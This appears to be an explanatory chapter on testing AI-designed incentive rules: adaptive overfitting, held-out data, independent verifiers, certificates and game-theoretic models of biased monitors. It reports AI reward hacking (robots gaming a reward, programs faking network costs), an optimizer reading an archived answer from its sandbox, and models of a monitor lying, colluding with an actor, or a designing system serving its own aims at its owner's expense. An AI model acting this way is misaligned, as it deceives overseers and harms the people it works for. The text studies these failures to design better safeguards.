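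A scorer can also work as written and still reward the wrong behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared systems in which a language model writes reward functions and a benchmark grades the trained robots. On the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the paper's two raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned about as much. In another task, a robot arm scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

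### Sample sizes for rules fixed in advance

When a test averages some quantity over random cases, the designer can allow for the number of candidates by using more cases. Suppose the quantity always lies between 0 and 1, as a deviation gain does after suitable scaling. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over n independent cases differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For m rules, the chance that at least one average is that far off is at most m times as large. To keep this chance below δ, the designer needs

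n = ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

Testing one rule to within an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 18,400 cases, and testing 10,000 rules requires about 64,500. The same cases can be used for every rule, and each further tenfold increase in the number of rules adds only about 11,500. Testing many rules therefore requires relatively few extra cases, provided the designer chooses all the rules before seeing any results.

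### Why an adaptive search breaks the bound

A search doesn't meet that condition, because it chooses later candidates based on how earlier ones scored on the same cases. Suppose two teams compete for a server in 10,000 test cases, and a rule's score is the share of cases in which it picks the team that values the server more. The search first tests 1,000 worthless rules, whose choices are unrelated to how much each team values the server. Each would be right half the time in the long run, but on these cases some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below.

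The search then reverses every rule that scored below 50% and builds one more rule, a majority vote among the 1,000. This rule scores about 60% on the test cases but would be right only half the time on new ones. If all 1,001 rules had been fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have limited the error in their scores to about 2.3 percentage points.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points to the same effect at Kaggle, which runs prediction contests. Contestants submit many models and see each one's score on a fixed test set. Kaggle then grades the best entries on a second test set, and the comparison often shows that contestants had fitted their models to the first.

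*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) summarises how the largest error grows with the number of rules, k, and the number of cases, n. A round is a batch of rules that the search chooses together. The last column omits constant factors and assumes 10,000 rules, a million cases and, in the last row, five rounds.

| How the search chooses and scores rules | Error grows like | Example |
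|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance, exact averages | √(log k / n) | 0.003 |
| Two or more rounds, exact averages | √(k/n) | 0.1 |
| Two or more rounds, noise added to each average | k^(1/4)/√n | 0.01 |
| r rounds, with a method suited to r | r√(log k)/√n | 0.015 |

A second round is enough to move from the first row to the second. Noise helps because it hides small chance differences that a search would otherwise exploit. With noise, n cases can support roughly n² adaptively chosen questions. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any method without randomness can fail after roughly n log n questions if the questioner has unlimited computing power. If the questioner's computing power is limited, pseudorandom numbers are enough, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

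### What fresh data, a separate verifier and a certificate restore

The simplest remedy is to set aside cases that the search never uses and test the finished rule on them once. Because the rule is fixed before the test, 18,400 cases are again enough, however the search found it. But if the rule fails and the search resumes using that result, the next final test needs new cases. To test 100 rules in turn, each on fresh cases, the designer would need about 41,500 cases per rule, or 4.1 million in all, for 95% confidence in all the results together. Simulating bidders takes only computing time, but a designer who relies on real bids may run out of cases.

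*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to use the same held-out cases repeatedly. The method compares a candidate's score on the search's own data with its score on the held-out cases. If the two roughly agree, it returns the first score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ, it returns the second score with noise added. It therefore uses up the held-out data mainly when the search has overfitted.

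Testing on fresh cases corrects for luck but not for a faulty test, so the program that scheduled three transactions out of 300 could score just as well on 300 new ones. To guard against such faults, the designer needs a verifier that the candidate can't influence. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, rebuilds each program from its source code and runs it under an account that can't read the expected answers or write the score. It also stops all the agent's processes before calculating the score. Its developers attacked the verifier during development and added a check after every successful attack.

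A separate verifier must also get its inputs from a trusted source. In another task that Oved and colleagues examined, programs planned how to send data across a network at low cost. The simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program itself submitted, so a program could understate the prices. All the data still arrived, so a check for complete delivery found nothing wrong. The exploit became visible only when they compared the submitted network with the real one. A verifier for an incentive rule should draw the agents' types itself and recalculate every payoff, instead of accepting figures that the rule's program reports.

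*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second AI agent, which reads the code of every candidate that passes and removes suspected exploits before the search can build on them. If such an agent misses 10% of bad candidates, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the share of bad candidates that get through falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 500 bad candidates gets through is then 39%, but with 5,000 it is back to 99%. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because plausible-looking code could mislead both checks.

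A certificate that covers every possible input also removes the sampling error, because there is no sample to overfit. The proof that a small auction network is monotone is such a certificate, so a designer can safely run that check on 10,000 candidates. An average of deviation-gain certificates still depends on a sample of true values, so a search can overfit that sample.

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) describes a search built around such a check. A language model or a classical method proposes the numbers for a spacecraft controller, together with a certificate that the controller behaves as required, and a separate program checks the certificate in exact arithmetic. In one docking experiment, a search that gave certified candidates a protected place found new certified designs in every run. Without that rule, it found none, and a search for certificates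 afterwards found them for only 2 of 9,399 controllers. Incentive rules may behave differently, but the result is a reason to run the check during the search as well as at the end.

In a related experiment, one AI optimizer read an archived answer that was accessible from its sandbox. This spoiled the comparison between optimizers, though it couldn't make a false certificate pass.

### A designer with its own preferences

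A search with no aim beyond its score has to try many candidates to find a faulty rule that passes the check, but a designing system that knows the test and has a reason to defeat it may need only one. It could deliberately write a rule like the earlier one, which rewards a single report out of 2¹⁰⁰, and random testing would almost certainly pass it. A full certificate would rule this out no matter who wrote the rule. But many rules can pass the same check, and the system could still choose the one that best serves its own aims.

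Bergemann and colleagues analyse this choice in a model with a human, a weak monitor and a strong actor. The human wants the actor's action a to match a state θ, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the human's loss is (a − θ)². The actor observes θ but prefers θ + b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². The monitor never sees θ but knows the actor's bias b, perhaps from reading its reasoning. The monitor has its own bias w, so its loss is (a − θ − w)². The monitor is the designer in this model because it sets the actor's incentives, while the human decides how much authority the monitor gets.

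#### Approve or reject

With the least authority, the monitor can only approve or reject the actor. If it approves, the actor chooses θ + b, and the human loses b². If it rejects, the action is fixed at 1/2, and the human loses 1/12 on average. The monitor compares its own losses, and approves if

(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w².

With w = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the monitor approves, because 0.04 is less than 0.093. The human would prefer that it reject the actor, because 0.09 is more than 1/12 (about 0.083).

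#### Limit actions

With more authority, the monitor decides which actions the actor may take. If b is larger than w, it sets a cap of 1 + 2w − b, which is 0.9 in the example. The actor chooses θ + 0.3 until it reaches the cap, which happens at θ = 0.6. Beyond that point, the actions that the monitor wants range from 0.7 to 1.1, and the cap sits at their average. If b is smaller than w, the monitor sets a minimum instead. Writing δ for b − w, the human's loss is

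δ² − (4/3)|δ|³ + 2wδ(1 − 2|δ|) + w²

as long as |δ| is below 1/2. For larger differences, the monitor fixes the action at 1/2 + w, and the human loses 1/12 + w².

#### Set rewards freely

With full authority, the monitor can attach any reward to any action. It charges the actor 2(b − w) per unit of a, so the actor maximises

−(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a,

which is highest at a = θ + w. This is exactly what the monitor wants. The human loses w², whatever the actor's bias.

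The table gives average losses for w = 0.1.

| Monitor's authority | Human's loss, b = 0 | Human's loss, b = 0.3 | Monitor's loss, b = 0 | Monitor's loss, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| Limit actions | 0.0027 | 0.063 | 0.0087 | 0.029 |
| Set rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

The monitor always does better with more authority, but the human benefits only if the actor is biased often enough. Suppose the actor's bias b is 0.3 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The human's average loss is 0.09p if the monitor can only approve or reject, 0.0027 + 0.0607p if it can limit actions, and 0.01 if it sets rewards. Approval is therefore best when p is below about 9%, limits between 9% and 12%, and rewards above 12%. Near these boundaries, a wrong choice adds little loss. At p = 10%, the losses are 0.0090 for approval, 0.0087 for limits and 0.0100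 for rewards. At 50%, they are 0.045, 0.033 and 0.010.

A more biased monitor should get less authority. If p is 5%, the human does best to let the monitor set rewards when its bias w is below about 0.058, limit actions when w is between about 0.058 and 0.083, and only approve or reject when w is higher. The human has to know the monitor's bias fairly precisely to use these thresholds.

### A menu that makes the monitor's bias irrelevant

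The human can do better still by restricting the reward schedules from which the monitor may choose. Each schedule on the menu of Bergemann and colleagues corresponds to a claim c about the actor's bias. Under every schedule, the actor may choose any action from 0 to 1 or one of two extreme actions, A and 1 − A, and nothing else. The schedule charges 2c per unit of a and adds a bonus of (A − 1)² for either extreme action. If the human knows that the monitor's bias is at most W in either direction, the menu works for any

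A > 1 + W + √(W² + 2W).

For W = 0.1, A must exceed 1.56. If A = 1.6, the extreme actions are 1.6 and −0.6, and the bonus is 0.36.

The charge reduces the actor's effective bias from b to b − c, because

−(a − θ − b)² − 2ca = −(a − θ − (b − c))² + terms that don't depend on a.

If the monitor claims c = b, the actor chooses θ, and the human loses nothing.

Without the extreme actions, a monitor with w = 0.1 could reduce its average loss from 0.010 to 0.0003 by claiming a bias of 0.2 when the true bias is 0.3, because the actor would then aim for θ + 0.1. The upper extreme action, 1.6, removes this incentive. The bonus makes the actor indifferent between 1 and 1.6 when it aims for exactly 1, so it jumps to 1.6 whenever it aims higher. After the false claim, this happens whenever θ is above 0.9, which raises the monitor's average loss to 0.030. The lower extreme action similarly deters a monitor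 with a negative bias from overstating b.

Small lies don't benefit this monitor either. If it understates b by a small amount d, it gains about 0.2d from the ordinary actions. But the actor then jumps to 1.6 in a share d of cases, and each jump leaves the monitor about 0.24 worse off than honesty would. The average loss is therefore about 0.24d, which is more than the gain.

The human needs only a bound W on the monitor's bias w, not its exact value, because the monitor's gain from lying grows in proportion to its bias, while the loss from a jump grows with the square of the jump's distance. Extreme actions that are far enough out (A > 2.62 for W = 0.5) therefore deter every monitor within the bound. Coupled rewards, in contrast, require the human to know the curve that links two agents' biases.

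### How much the menu depends on its assumptions

The monitor has to know the actor's bias precisely. If its estimate is off by 0.05 in either direction but it treats the estimate as exact, the actor takes an extreme action in 5% of cases, and the human's average loss is 0.022. With the same errors and w = 0.1, the human's average loss would be 0.0125 under a monitor that sets rewards freely. The menu is better only if the errors are smaller than about 0.027.

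The menu also depends on quadratic payoffs and a bias that is the same in every state. Suppose the actor wants 1.3θ instead of θ + 0.3. A constant charge per unit shifts every action by the same amount, so it can't correct an error that grows with θ. Even the best constant charge would leave the human with a loss of about 0.0075. A charge that rises with the square of the action would work, but the human would have to know the form of the bias to put it on the menu.

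The extreme actions have to be real options. If the monitor knew the human would block them, it could lie safely. But in this model, an action bad enough to deter the monitor is about as bad for the human. An actor that is still learning may try 1.6 at random. If it does so in 1% of rounds, the human loses about 0.013 per round from this alone, more than the 0.010 the human would lose if the monitor set rewards freely. A safer design would use an outcome that the monitor strongly dislikes but the human can tolerate, such as a long suspension of the task, though the human would have to know that the monitor dislikes it.

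Finally, the monitor and the actor must not collude. Suppose the monitor again claims 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the actor promises never to take an extreme action. The monitor's loss falls from 0.010 to 0.0003. The actor gains about 0.11 on average from the lower charge and gives up only 0.006 by keeping its promise. Both therefore prefer the deal to honesty, and the human's loss rises from 0 to about 0.009. The actor would do better to break its promise in a single encounter, but repeated dealings or the ability to commit by showing its code could give it a reason to keep it.

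### A designer that openly works for itself

In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, the monitor's aim differs from the human's only by a shift. A designing system could also care about something else, such as its own income. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, study a designer that maximises the average of

g(o) + π₁ + … + π_N,

where g(o) is the designer's own value for outcome o, and πᵢ is the payment from agent i. The agents' utilities don't appear in this objective. They matter only through two constraints: honesty must be each agent's best choice, and no agent may end up worse off than if it had stayed out. Without the second constraint, the designer could charge unlimited amounts.

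Finding the best deterministic rule is NP-complete even with a single agent and a designer that cares only about payments. The proof starts from a logical formula with several conditions. Some of the agent's types represent the formula's variables, and the designer sells each of these types either "true" or "false". Other types represent the conditions, and each would pay slightly more for its own outcome unless a "true" or "false" outcome already on sale satisfies its condition at a lower price. The designer therefore earns most by satisfying as few conditions as possible, which is a known NP-complete problem.

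When the number of agents is fixed, allowing lotteries turns the search into a linear program, as it does for a designer that maximises the agents' welfare. Conitzer and Sandholm prove the same contrast for one type of multi-item auction in *Self-interested Automated Mechanism Design and Implications for Optimal Combinatorial Auctions*.

The two constraints protect the agents whatever the designer wants, and anyone can check the constraints without knowing g. But they protect only agents that respond well to the rule. The learning buyer described earlier was free to stop bidding, but it kept paying 1 for an item it valued at 1/2.

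The constraints also don't protect a person who delegates the design to an AI system. Suppose the system sets the terms on which its owner sells a service. A customer values the standard version at 10 and a version that shares the customer's data with the system's developer at 6. The owner receives the payments, but the system also counts a benefit of 5 from data sharing. Selling the standard version for 10 is worth 10 to the system, and selling the other version for 6 is worth 11, so it chooses the second and the owner receives 4 less. The customer has no reason to lie and is no worse off than if it had refused, so the rule passes both checks.

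The owner can detect this loss by solving the linear program again with its own objective. Here the optimum is 10, so a rule that earns 6 falls short. In larger problems, an upper bound on the optimum is enough. If the rule earns within 0.5 of that bound, the owner can't have lost more than 0.5 to the system's own aims. But the owner has to list the outcomes and types independently, because a system that supplied the list could leave out the standard version.
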